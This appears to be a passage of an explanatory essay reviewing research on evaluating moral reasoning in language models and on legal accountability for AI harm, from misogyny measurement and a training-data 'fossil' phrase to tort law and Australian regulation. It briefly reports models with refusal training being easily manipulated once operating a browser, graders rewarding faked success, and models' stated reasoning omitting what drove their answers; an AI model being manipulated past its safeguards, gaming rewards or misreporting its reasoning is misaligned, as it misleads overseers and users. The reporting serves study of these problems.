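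The combined judgements may not be coherent. Suppose three people agree that a nurse should report a colleague's mistake if, and only if, it was both harmful and careless. One thinks it was both, one thinks it was only harmful, and one thinks it was only careless. A majority then believes that the mistake was harmful, a majority that it was careless, and a majority that the nurse should not report it, so a model that matched the majority on every question would give contradictory answers.

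Snoswell and colleagues would rather expect models to be reasonable, as people in a plural society expect of each other. They describe a reasonable agent as one that reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, justifies them with adequate reasons, treats morally similar cases alike and makes reasonable mistakes. Others can then predict what the agent will do and cooperate with it even where they disagree. Users or communities should be able to steer the model towards their own outlook within the acceptable range, but only 13 of the 69 papers tested this.

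The argument shows that votes can't supply a ground truth. It leaves open whether moral questions have right answers, but that is enough, because a benchmark needs an answer key that somebody can write. The proposed replacement still needs part of a key, because somebody has to say where the acceptable range ends. That brings back Snoswell's earlier question of who chooses the values, though with less to decide. The authors are also inconsistent about how new the idea is, since they count ten papers that check whether verdicts fall within acceptable bounds and later call this target "still untouched".

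### The capability overhang

Snoswell and colleagues claim that language models understand morals far better than they behave, a gap they call a "capability overhang". As evidence, they cite research in which models applied norms inconsistently when deciding whether to recommend calling the police, and other work in which models that had learned to refuse harmful requests were easy to manipulate once they operated a web browser.

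If the gap exists, developers could have a model that recognises good moral reasoning grade another model's attempts, since checking an answer is generally easier than producing one. They could then use the grades to improve the second model's behaviour through reinforcement learning. But fine-tuning amplifies whatever the grader wrongly rewards, as in the earlier example of faked success, and a grader of moral reasoning might reward eloquence over sound reasoning. The claim also fits badly with Snoswell's statement in October 2025 that current systems string words together without understanding them.

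### Tidy cases and cluttered ones

Kilov and colleagues ran two experiments on the same six models: GPT-4o and o1 from OpenAI, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek V3. In each experiment, the models read 12 short vignettes and answered five questions about each. They listed up to five morally relevant features, divided 100 points of importance among them, explained why each mattered, recommended an action and named any further information that would help. Lay people answered the same questions. Judges (590 in the first experiment, 586 in the second) then compared answers in pairs and chose the better one for each question.

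In the first experiment, the researchers used vignettes from published work, including the Heinz dilemma, in which a man can't afford the drug that would save his wife. No model did significantly worse than the lay people on any question, and GPT-4o did significantly better on four of the five.

The second experiment used new vignettes. The researchers selected 30 stories from an unpublished pool of 351 and had GPT-4o remove morally loaded language and add irrelevant detail. An independent moral philosopher then chose the best 12. In one of them, Ethan, a volunteer at a cat rescue, inspects the home of people who hope to adopt a cat. Along with recent rain, a train and barking dogs, the story mentions three thin children in threadbare clothes who try to hug him, but it never uses the word "neglect".

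The table gives the models' Bradley–Terry scores for the first question, on spotting what matters, with the lay answers set at zero. The percentage in brackets is how often judges would prefer the model's answer to the lay one.

| Model | Published vignettes | New vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +0.33 (58%) | No significant difference |
| o1 | +0.24 (56%) | No significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.17 (54%) | −0.14 (47%) |
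| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +0.14 (53%) | −0.35 (41%) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference | −0.21 (45%) |
| Llama 3.3 | No significant difference | No significant difference |

On the new vignettes, Claude and Gemini also did worse than lay people at weighting the features. No model differed significantly from lay people in giving reasons or reaching conclusions, and Gemini did better than they did at naming missing information. Kilov and colleagues conclude that existing tests may substantially overestimate moral reasoning in language models, because those tests don't require models to notice what matters.

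### Other explanations for the reversal

The differences are small. Even at Claude's −0.35, judges preferred its answer in about two comparisons out of five. DeepSeek's result only just passes the 5 per cent threshold for significance, and with 30 comparisons between models and lay people in each experiment, chance alone would produce one or two results like it. Claude's result is too strong to dismiss as chance. The judges also agreed with each other only moderately. In the second experiment, an average of 73 per cent sided with the majority, but with eight or nine judges per item, the average would be about 64 per cent if they had chosen at random.

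A more serious problem is that the researchers collected four to six lay answers to each vignette and used only the one they thought best, while they took the first answer from each model. If the judges shared the researchers' taste, the best of five answers would on average beat 83 per cent of lay answers. The comparison therefore understates how well the models did against a typical person, both in the first experiment, where they succeeded, and in the second, where they failed.

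The zero point may also have moved, because a new group of lay people answered in the second experiment. If their best answers were slightly better, so that judges would have chosen them over the first group's in 57 per cent of comparisons, every model's score would drop by about 0.3 without any change in the models. That would explain more than half of Claude's fall from +0.14 to −0.35.

The judges also changed between experiments. In the first, 69 per cent lived in the United States or Canada, and in the second, 73 per cent lived in the United Kingdom. GPT-4o rewrote the new vignettes and was also one of the models tested, so it may have had an advantage in interpreting its own prose. The rewriting did not remove every cue, since one vignette explicitly states that governments might use a company's technology to track political dissidents.

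Professional philosophers answered the new vignettes too, and did no better than the lay people on any question. Kilov and colleagues infer that the two groups reason roughly equally well about such cases. But the lay judges may not have recognised what the philosophers did well, in which case the scores partly measure how convincing an answer looks. The experiment relies on "subjective human judgments of quality", which Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar criticise other researchers for relying on in *Beyond Verdicts*.

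It is fair to conclude that success on tidy cases doesn't guarantee success on cluttered ones, and that Claude 3.7 Sonnet in particular did worse than a good lay answer at identifying what mattered. All six models date from 2024 or early 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to how models of late 2026 would do. OpenAI, which helped fund the work, made two of the six, and neither did significantly worse than lay people on the new vignettes. The team published the prompts and the models' answers, so readers can check for favouritism.

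### Lazar's reply

Lazar has since defended a more optimistic view. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) re-examined MoReBench, a set of moral dilemmas for which philosophers wrote marking rubrics. When models write an ordinary analysis of a dilemma, they typically satisfy 60 to 75 per cent of the rubric. Zhu and Lazar thought this comparison was unfair because a good analysis needn't mention every consideration, so they asked the models to write rubrics, as the philosophers had. On 100 cases, the rubrics from Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 captured 84, 88 and 89 per cent of the content of the philosophers' rubrics.

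The results for small models make these figures harder to interpret. Llama 3.1 8B captured 86 per cent, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, though its analyses scored only 53.5 per cent. Zhu and Lazar infer that even small models know the relevant considerations. Alternatively, a long list of stock considerations, such as harm, consent and trust, may cover most of what a philosopher would write about any dilemma. Marking answers against the rubric for a different dilemma would help to tell these explanations apart.

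The models' rubrics also contained 2.26 times as many unique points as the philosophers', on cases the researchers had chosen to favour the philosophers. About four-fifths of the surplus came from points about framing, practical wisdom and uncertainty. The philosophers had slightly more unique points than the models on consequences and harm (917 against 878).

Zhu and Lazar also found that 44 per cent of the criteria in the philosophers' rubrics broke the benchmark's own rule that a criterion should reflect what most good answers would include. GPT-5.4 rewrote these criteria and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes. The average score then rose from 71 to 89 per cent, and the gap between the best and worst models shrank from 11.7 points to 7.6. The rewriting corrected a real fault, but it also made the criteria more general, and so easier to meet.

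None of this tests moral sensitivity in noisy situations, because the dilemmas are tidy and asking for a rubric prompts the model to look for moral considerations. Zhu and Lazar accept that a model could do well on their task and still fail when it has to work out for itself what matters. Their result therefore supports the first experiment in *Discerning What Matters* but doesn't address the second.

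### The same case with and without noise

A month later, Snoswell's four co-authors on *Discerning What Matters* tested the effect of noise directly, without him, in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues, 2026). They asked eight newer models to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 cases, first in a clean version and then with short emotional stories, irrelevant details or an unrelated chat history added as distractions. They compared each model with its own results on the clean version, so the baseline did not shift as it had in the earlier experiment.

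The researchers converted the features into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then scored how closely the noisy and clean answers matched, with 1 being a perfect match. The models averaged between 0.80 and 0.86. Answers to unrelated cases scored between 0.57 and 0.69, depending on the model. The distractions often changed how many features a model listed, but the content stayed similar. A much weaker model scored at or below the level for unrelated cases in several conditions, so the measure can detect at least large failures.

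The measure could still miss a small but important shift. Suppose a model lists ten features of Ethan's visit, and noise makes it drop the possible neglect of the children. If the other nine features match at 0.88 and the closest match for the lost one scores 0.6, the average is 0.85, near the top of the reported range. The authors acknowledge that their measure may be too coarse to register some moral shifts, and that a model which gave generic, template-like answers would look perfectly stable. Their results make it unlikely that strong models of 2026 generally lose track of what matters in cluttered text, but the models may still do so sometimes. The models were also told to look for moral features, whereas an agent at work would have to recognise the need unprompted.

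### Consistency of verdicts

A model can list the right considerations without basing its decision on them. In the Nature paper *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, Julia Haas and colleagues (2026) distinguish moral performance, or giving acceptable answers, from moral competence, or giving them for morally appropriate reasons. UAB, co-author Joshua May's university, quotes the paper as calling proof of competence probably "the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale". Snoswell and colleagues raised a similar concern, noting that nobody had checked whether models' justifications were the real basis of their verdicts.

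Consistency is the easiest of the four marks of a reasonable agent to test, because the tester doesn't need to know the right answers. Oh and Demberg (2025) had already found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that models' answers were highly sensitive to changes as trivial as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)".

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, September 2026) extended such tests to models acting as agents. The researchers put nine models through three simulated jobs. In one, the model detects a chemical leak and must either intervene at once or obey an instruction to wait for legal review. The researchers wrote five paraphrases of each scenario at five levels of stakes and ran every version 100 times. For eight of the nine models, paraphrasing alone changed how often the model chose an action by more than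 50 percentage points in at least one scenario. The largest change for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 99 points.

These are each model's worst results, so they exaggerate the usual instability. The models mostly responded sensibly when the stakes changed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended an upgrade to a confused elderly customer 96 per cent of the time when it cost little, and 2 per cent of the time when it cost half the customer's monthly pension. Libert and colleagues suggest that alignment cannot yet meaningfully apply to agents built on language models. That is a strong conclusion to draw from three scenarios, especially as Llama 3.3 got a perfect score on the chemical spill scenario.

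*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether models' moral verdicts are consistent with one another. The researchers asked five models which of two wrongs was worse, for every pairing of seven moral principles. If a model judges cruelty worse than disloyalty, and disloyalty worse than disrespect, it should judge cruelty worse than disrespect. Otherwise no ranking of the principles can explain its choices. Of 60 sets of choices, 36 fitted a ranking when the researchers counted only which option the model favoured, and eight did when they required the model to favour it with at least 90 per cent probability.

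Coin tosses would produce a consistent ranking of seven principles in only about one in 400 sets of choices, so the models' choices were far more ordered than chance. But swapping which wrong came first changed the ranking, or how the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. When the researchers averaged all the choices, four of the five models appeared to share almost the same stable ranking, but it matched none of the individual sets. Averaging had created a preference that wasn't there, whereas in the earlier example of the two routes it hid two clear ones. Wasson and colleagues had to switch reasoning off to read the models' probabilities, so their results may not hold for models that reason before answering.

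The new evidence gives some support to the capability overhang. GPT-5.4, GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 Plus were tested on both the 1,000-case test of moral sensitivity and the agent scenarios. In the first, they listed much the same considerations after the researchers added noise. In the second, paraphrasing shifted their decisions by as much as 97, 86 and 55 points respectively. The two teams used different cases and settings, so the contrast is only suggestive. A direct test would have the same model both list what matters and act in the same cases.

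## Harm from language models and who answers for it

When a language model harms someone, accountability means that someone must explain the harm to others who can impose consequences. It differs from transparency, which means that outsiders can see how a system works, and from explainability, which means that someone can work out why it produced a particular result. Suppose a hotel-booking site ranks an expensive room above a cheaper one. The site is transparent if it publishes its ranking formula. The ranking is explainable if an expert can show that a commission decided the order. The company is accountable only if a customer, regulator or court can demand that explanation and impose a penalty.

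A company can therefore publish a great deal and still not be accountable to anyone. The American Society of Comparative Law's *AI's "Black Box" Problem* similarly argues that calls for transparency or explainability in legal decisions won't solve every problem that opacity causes. Snoswell's work on accountability starts a step earlier, with how to detect harm.

### Measuring misogyny

At a workshop in Singapore in December 2023, Snoswell and co-authors presented early results on measuring misogyny in machine-written text. Researchers often measured harmful text with toxicity classifiers, programs that score how offensive a passage is. The team tested whether these scores detect misogyny in particular.

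Snoswell and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on each of two Reddit communities of "incels" (people who call themselves involuntarily celibate), one known to be more misogynistic than the other. A good measure of misogyny should score the two models' output differently. An open-source toxicity classifier found no meaningful difference, but a specialist list of misogynistic terms did, and its results matched the known difference between the communities.

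A general toxicity score might rate a lonely man's curses at his own life as highly toxic, but not a politely worded post against letting women vote. General scores don't always miss differences in misogyny, though. *The Evolution of the Manosphere Across the Web* (2020) compared a wider range of online men's communities and found that incels and a separatist group called MGTOW scored appreciably higher than most others on both toxicity and misogyny. The 2023 result is therefore best read as a warning that a toxicity score can miss a difference in misogyny. It also doesn't show how misogynistic commercial chatbots are, because the team made its two models differ on purpose.

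Word lists have their own faults. Farrell and colleagues built the list in question from feminist critiques of language, and it has about 1,300 terms in nine categories. *Quarantined! Examining the Effects of a Community-Wide Moderation Intervention on Reddit* (2020) reports a manual check of 100 posts from the forum TheRedPill that contained at least one listed term, of which 87 were misogynistic. This check can't measure how many misogynistic posts contained none of the terms.

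The 87 per cent also depends on how common misogynistic posts are in the forum. If half of all posts are misogynistic, and the list flags 40 per cent of those and 6 per cent of the rest, about 87 per cent of the flagged posts are misogynistic. In a forum where only 5 per cent of posts are misogynistic, that share would fall to about a quarter. The list would flag 23 per cent of posts in the first forum and 8 per cent in the second, so it would rank the forums correctly but show a tenfold difference as roughly threefold.

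Vocabulary changes too, so a fixed list of terms will miss words that users coin later. In *The incel lexicon*, Gothard, Dewhurst and colleagues (2021) tracked coded terms through about three million Reddit comments and described how the incel community created and normalised an extensive misogynist vocabulary. A developer could also block every listed word and get a perfect score on a test based on the list, even if the model still expresses contempt for women in ordinary English.

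Some later measures distinguish abuse by its target. *A Holistic Indicator of Polarization to Measure Online Sexism* (2024) scores toxicity towards women and towards men separately and compares each community with random Reddit comments. Two of the communities, neither of which Reddit had banned, did not score significantly higher than the random sample. Without that baseline, a reader might have mistaken toxicity common across Reddit for a feature of those two communities.

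Other researchers have retrained language models to detect abuse, producing models such as HateBERT, a version of Google's BERT. Researchers also still use word lists. *The Radicalization Pipeline* (2026), a paper on predicting online misogyny, cites both HateBERT and a lexicon of radicalisation in incel communities. Using both methods makes sense, since a list shows exactly which words triggered it and a trained classifier can respond to context.

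### A scanning error that became a scientific term

Some harms are harder to attribute to anyone because they begin in the training data. Snoswell's best-known example is the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", which sounds technical but means nothing. In *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025) call it a "digital fossil", an error that AI systems preserve and reinforce.

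The phrase seems to have come from two unrelated mistakes. Digitising two 1950s papers from the journal *Bacteriological Reviews* joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the next. Gizmodo's *A Scanning Error Created a Fake Science Term* credits Retraction Watch, a site that reports on faulty research, with first describing the column mix-up. The phrase later appeared in English captions and abstracts of two Iranian papers, from 2017 and 2019, probably through a translation error. Scanning electron microscopy is a real technique, and the Farsi words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot.

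Snoswell and colleagues tested whether language models had learned the phrase by giving them snippets of the original papers and checking how the models continued the text. GPT-3 consistently produced the nonsense phrase, while the earlier models GPT-2 and BERT did not. For one snippet, the 17 most likely continuations from a version of GPT-3.5 all contained it. The error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The researchers then compared what they knew about the models' training data and concluded that the most likely source was CommonCrawl, a huge collection of scraped web pages.

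That inference is reasonable but not conclusive. GPT-3 was also more than 100 times the size of GPT-2, and larger models are better at memorising rare phrases, so the difference in size could produce the same pattern. The test also doesn't establish that AI wrote the phrase into any particular paper. By April 2025, the phrase appeared in 22 papers on Google Scholar, and the two Iranian ones came out before GPT-3 existed. Other authors could have made the same translation error without a chatbot.

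Outsiders can't easily correct the models. CommonCrawl runs to millions of gigabytes, more than most researchers outside large companies can process. OpenAI and many other developers don't give precise details of their training data, and copyright takedowns have hampered attempts to reconstruct it. Snoswell and colleagues point out that deleting every page containing the phrase would also remove legitimate discussions of it, including their own article.

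The last objection is weak when the error is known. A developer would lose almost nothing by removing a few articles about a nonsense phrase, and keeping them might teach later models that the phrase is a mistake. The error has lasted through several models, but this does not establish the essay's suggestion that it may now be permanent. Errors that nobody has found are a stronger worry. Witzenberger told Freethink, in *AI thinks "vegetative electron microscopy" is real*, that many other problematic or nonsense words can get into a model. Problematic Paper Screener, an automatic tool, now flags this phrase as a sign of possible AI writing, but somebody had to notice the phrase first.

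The essay attributes such errors to processes that "no single actor controls". That is true of how the phrase arose, but a journal still decides what it publishes. Elsevier first tried to justify the term and later issued a correction, and a Springer Nature journal retracted another paper amid a dispute. Publishers are the easiest party to hold to account here because they can check the papers they have without access to any AI company's data.

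Text written by AI can also end up in the training data of later models. Some researchers fear this will lead to model collapse, in which models trained on other models' output get steadily worse. In a 2024 essay, Snoswell thought a catastrophe unlikely because human and AI text would accumulate side by side. To see why accumulation matters, suppose each generation of a model estimates the average and variance of some measurement from ten samples, then produces ten new ones. If the next generation uses only the new samples, the expected variance falls to about 12 per cent of the original after 20 generations. If it also uses all the earlier samples, the expected variance never falls below about 84 per cent. Snoswell's prediction has held up so far, since the best models improved greatly between 2024 and late 2026. But developers also filter their data, so we can't infer from this progress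 what unfiltered AI text would do.

### What an injured person has to prove

When an AI system injures someone, a lawsuit can force an explanation and compensation. Snoswell studied such lawsuits with Henry Fraser, a legal scholar, and Rhyle Simcock, then a doctoral student, in *AI Opacity and Explainability in Tort Litigation* (2022). Tort is the part of civil law under which people sue for harm. According to Dela Cruz's summary, *ACM FAccT 2022* (2022), the paper covers misleading conduct, negligence and liability for products with safety defects, and matches methods for explaining AI to what a claimant must prove in each.

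In negligence, a claimant generally has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care, that this failure caused the injury, and that the law recognises the resulting damage. In March 2022, for example, a Tesla Model 3 in "autopilot" mode hit a pedestrian in Australia and caused life-threatening injuries. The injury would be easy to prove, and a carmaker can plainly foresee that a badly designed car will hurt people on the road. It would be harder to prove that the carmaker was careless and that this caused the crash.

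In *When self-driving cars crash, who's responsible?*, an essay for the public, Snoswell, Fraser and Simcock (2022) discuss carelessness using *Donoghue v Stevenson*, in which a woman found a decomposing snail in her ginger beer. They read the case as requiring the manufacturer to run a safe bottling process, not to predict what snails would do. Likewise, an AI developer can't foresee everything its system will do but can test, audit and monitor it. They make a small mistake in saying that the court found the manufacturer negligent. The House of Lords ruled only that the woman could sue, and the case settled before anyone had to prove how the snail got into the bottle.

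Negligence is difficult to prove when a system is opaque. Australian negligence law requires less precaution against unlikely or minor risks, and less where precautions would reduce the overall benefit of an activity. A claimant therefore needs to know what the developer tested, which risks it found and what a further precaution would have cost. Most of this information is in the developer's files. Even full access to the neural network wouldn't provide it, because the network's weights don't show which tests the developer chose not to run.

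Victims may also struggle to prove causation. Suppose proper testing would have prevented 40 out of every 100 crashes of a certain kind. Any one crash would then more likely than not have happened anyway, so each of the 100 victims could lose in court, and the manufacturer would pay nothing for the 40 avoidable crashes. Explainable AI could decide such cases by showing what went wrong in each car, and so which crashes were avoidable.

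### Ways around the black box

The paper assesses combinations of expert evidence, legal argument, court procedure and technical methods of explanation. Its starting point was a case in which the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission sued the booking site Trivago in the Federal Court of Australia for misleading consumers about hotel prices. Trivago had claimed to help people find the cheapest rates, but its algorithm gave significant weight to which booking site paid it the most per click. In April 2022 the court ordered Trivago to pay 44.7 million Australian dollars.

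According to SCL's *The Deceptive Algorithm in Court*, the ACCC's expert, a data scientist, used test data to infer how much those payments seemed to affect the ranking. Snoswell and colleagues stress that the expert produced compelling evidence without full access to the system. Trivago also called an expert, and the court protected the company's intellectual property through rules for disclosing evidence. Snoswell and colleagues call the case "encouraging" but concede that such evidence requires close collaboration between lawyers and technical experts and will probably be expensive.

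The case was easier than a negligence claim in important ways. The ACCC had to show that Trivago's conduct was misleading or likely to mislead, which doesn't require proof that the company was careless or that it injured a particular person. HSF Kramer (2026) notes that the court based its decision on the overall impression the website gave, not on any single false statement. An expert can also compare thousands of hotel offers with their prices, whereas an expert studying a crash has only one event to examine. Finally, the claimant was a national regulator that could pay for experts. An injured pedestrian would have to raise that money or find a lawyer willing to take the financial risk.

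Methods for explaining a decision after the fact could reduce the guesswork. The essay retells a well-known example in which a classifier mistook a husky for a wolf, and an explanation method showed that it had relied on the snow in the background. In court, this would be a clue that the developer had tested too few dogs in snow. The claimant would still have to show that a reasonable developer would have tested more. The explanation may also be wrong. A chatbot's own account of its behaviour is poor evidence, because tests by Turpin and colleagues in 2023 and by Anthropic in 2025 found that models' stated reasoning often leaves out what drove the answer.

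A different legal argument can make such explanations less necessary. In *ADM+S Submission to the Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence*, to which Snoswell contributed, Weatherall, Angus and colleagues (2024) ask whether courts could look for fault in non-technical choices about design, documentation, risk management, deployment and marketing. A claimant could then argue, without explaining any of the neural network's decisions, that a company sold a driver-assistance system under a name that encouraged people to stop watching the road. But a company with good records and a clear manual might still have built a dangerous car, so courts couldn't rely on paperwork alone.

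Some American proposals would go further. Ramakrishnan wants courts to let a claim reach the jury without further evidence of carelessness when a model clearly violates legitimate expectations of safe performance, or behaves much like a person committing a crime or an intentional wrong. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* argues that models are opaque because developers choose to put accuracy and efficiency ahead of interpretability, and would make it easier for claimants to meet the requirement that harm be foreseeable.

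Both ideas put more of the burden on the party that knows more. But a developer may have a good reason to choose an opaque system. If it crashes half as often as an interpretable one, choosing it saves lives, and a rule that treats opacity as a fault would discourage that choice. Ramakrishnan's proposal handles this case better, because it depends on what the model did and leaves the jury free to side with the developer.

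Court procedure addresses secrecy, which is often the bigger obstacle. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *The Black Box is Usually a Choice* distinguishes three kinds of opacity and describes only one as technical. Its example is nH Predict, an algorithm at the centre of a lawsuit against the American health insurer UnitedHealth. The company fought for years to limit what it had to disclose. In March 2026 a federal court in Minnesota ordered it to hand over policies, training materials, employee performance records and documents on how its internal AI review board worked. Such records can show whether a company took care. But the delay favours whichever side can wait longer, and a court cannot order a company to produce results from tests it never ran.

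### Rules that apply before the harm

Snoswell, Fraser and Simcock suggested in 2022 that regulators could make later lawsuits easier by requiring AI companies to document their systems. The May 2024 Senate submission argued more broadly for acting early, though it notes that not every contributor agrees with every point. AI can do harm at a speed and scale that individual lawsuits can't match, so the submission favours adding duties to reduce risk during design, development and use. Where harm is widespread but slight for each person, it suggests class actions or letting representative groups sue.

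The submission also describes how responsibility can become unclear when a chatbot combines one firm's model with another's data and a third firm's app. In its assessment, existing consumer guarantees are likely to cover the app provider but probably not the company that made the underlying model, even though only that company may be able to fix the fault. It therefore raises the question of whether the law should widen the definition of a manufacturer and extend product liability to software updates that introduce defects.

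In September 2024 the Australian Government's *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024) proposed mandatory "guardrails" for AI in high-risk settings. Developers and deployers would have had duties covering risk management, testing, transparency, accountability and data governance. According to BABL AI's *Australian Government Wants Responses on Proposals for Mandatory AI Guardrails*, the proposal suggested judging whether a system was high-risk by its intended use and the harm it could do. One option was a new AI law for the whole economy. ADM+S's *Australian Government proposes 'Mandatory Guardrails' for High-Risk AI* (2024) reports that three of the centre's professors sat on the expert group that led the work, so the centre was supporting a proposal that its own members had helped develop.

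The policy library APO lists two responses under Snoswell's name, although its summaries credit other authors. The first is *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*, in which Angus, Bailo and colleagues (2024) call the guardrails incomplete but worth introducing at once. They ask for an AI Act covering the public and private sectors, with possible exceptions for heavily regulated industries and stricter standards for government. Binding instruments that parliament can strike down would set the details, including what counts as high-risk, so the rules could change without a new Act each time. A central AI body, perhaps temporary, would keep the system up to date.

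In the second response, *Response to proposals paper on introducing mandatory guardrails for AI*, Reddy, Ouyang and colleagues support guardrails for high-risk uses but recommend amending existing laws in the near term. They also doubt that prevention and mandatory standards alone can deal with discrimination, surveillance or the erosion of cultural and data sovereignty. Amendments could come sooner and would leave specialist regulators in charge of medicine or transport. A single Act would do more about gaps between sectors, where general-purpose chatbots are most likely to fall.

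The government has since moved towards relying on existing law. The Australian Treasury (2025) reviewed how consumer law applies to AI, including the practical barriers to getting a remedy and the difficulty of establishing liability along a supply chain. According to Clayton Utz's *Fitness for purpose in a different sense*, the review concluded that the core protections already extend to AI and that the law needs no separate AI chapter. In its National AI Plan of December 2025, the government set aside the mandatory guardrails and chose to build on existing laws, with a new AI Safety Institute to advise on risks.

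That choice is defensible where the law already fits, as it did for Trivago, but it does less for the pedestrian. Consumer law can make a manufacturer liable for a safety defect without proof of carelessness, but the injured person must still show that the car was defective and that the defect caused the crash. The guardrails would have required developers of high-risk systems to test them and manage their risks before anyone got hurt, and the records of that work could have served as evidence. Without that requirement, a claimant has to rely on whatever records the company chose to keep.
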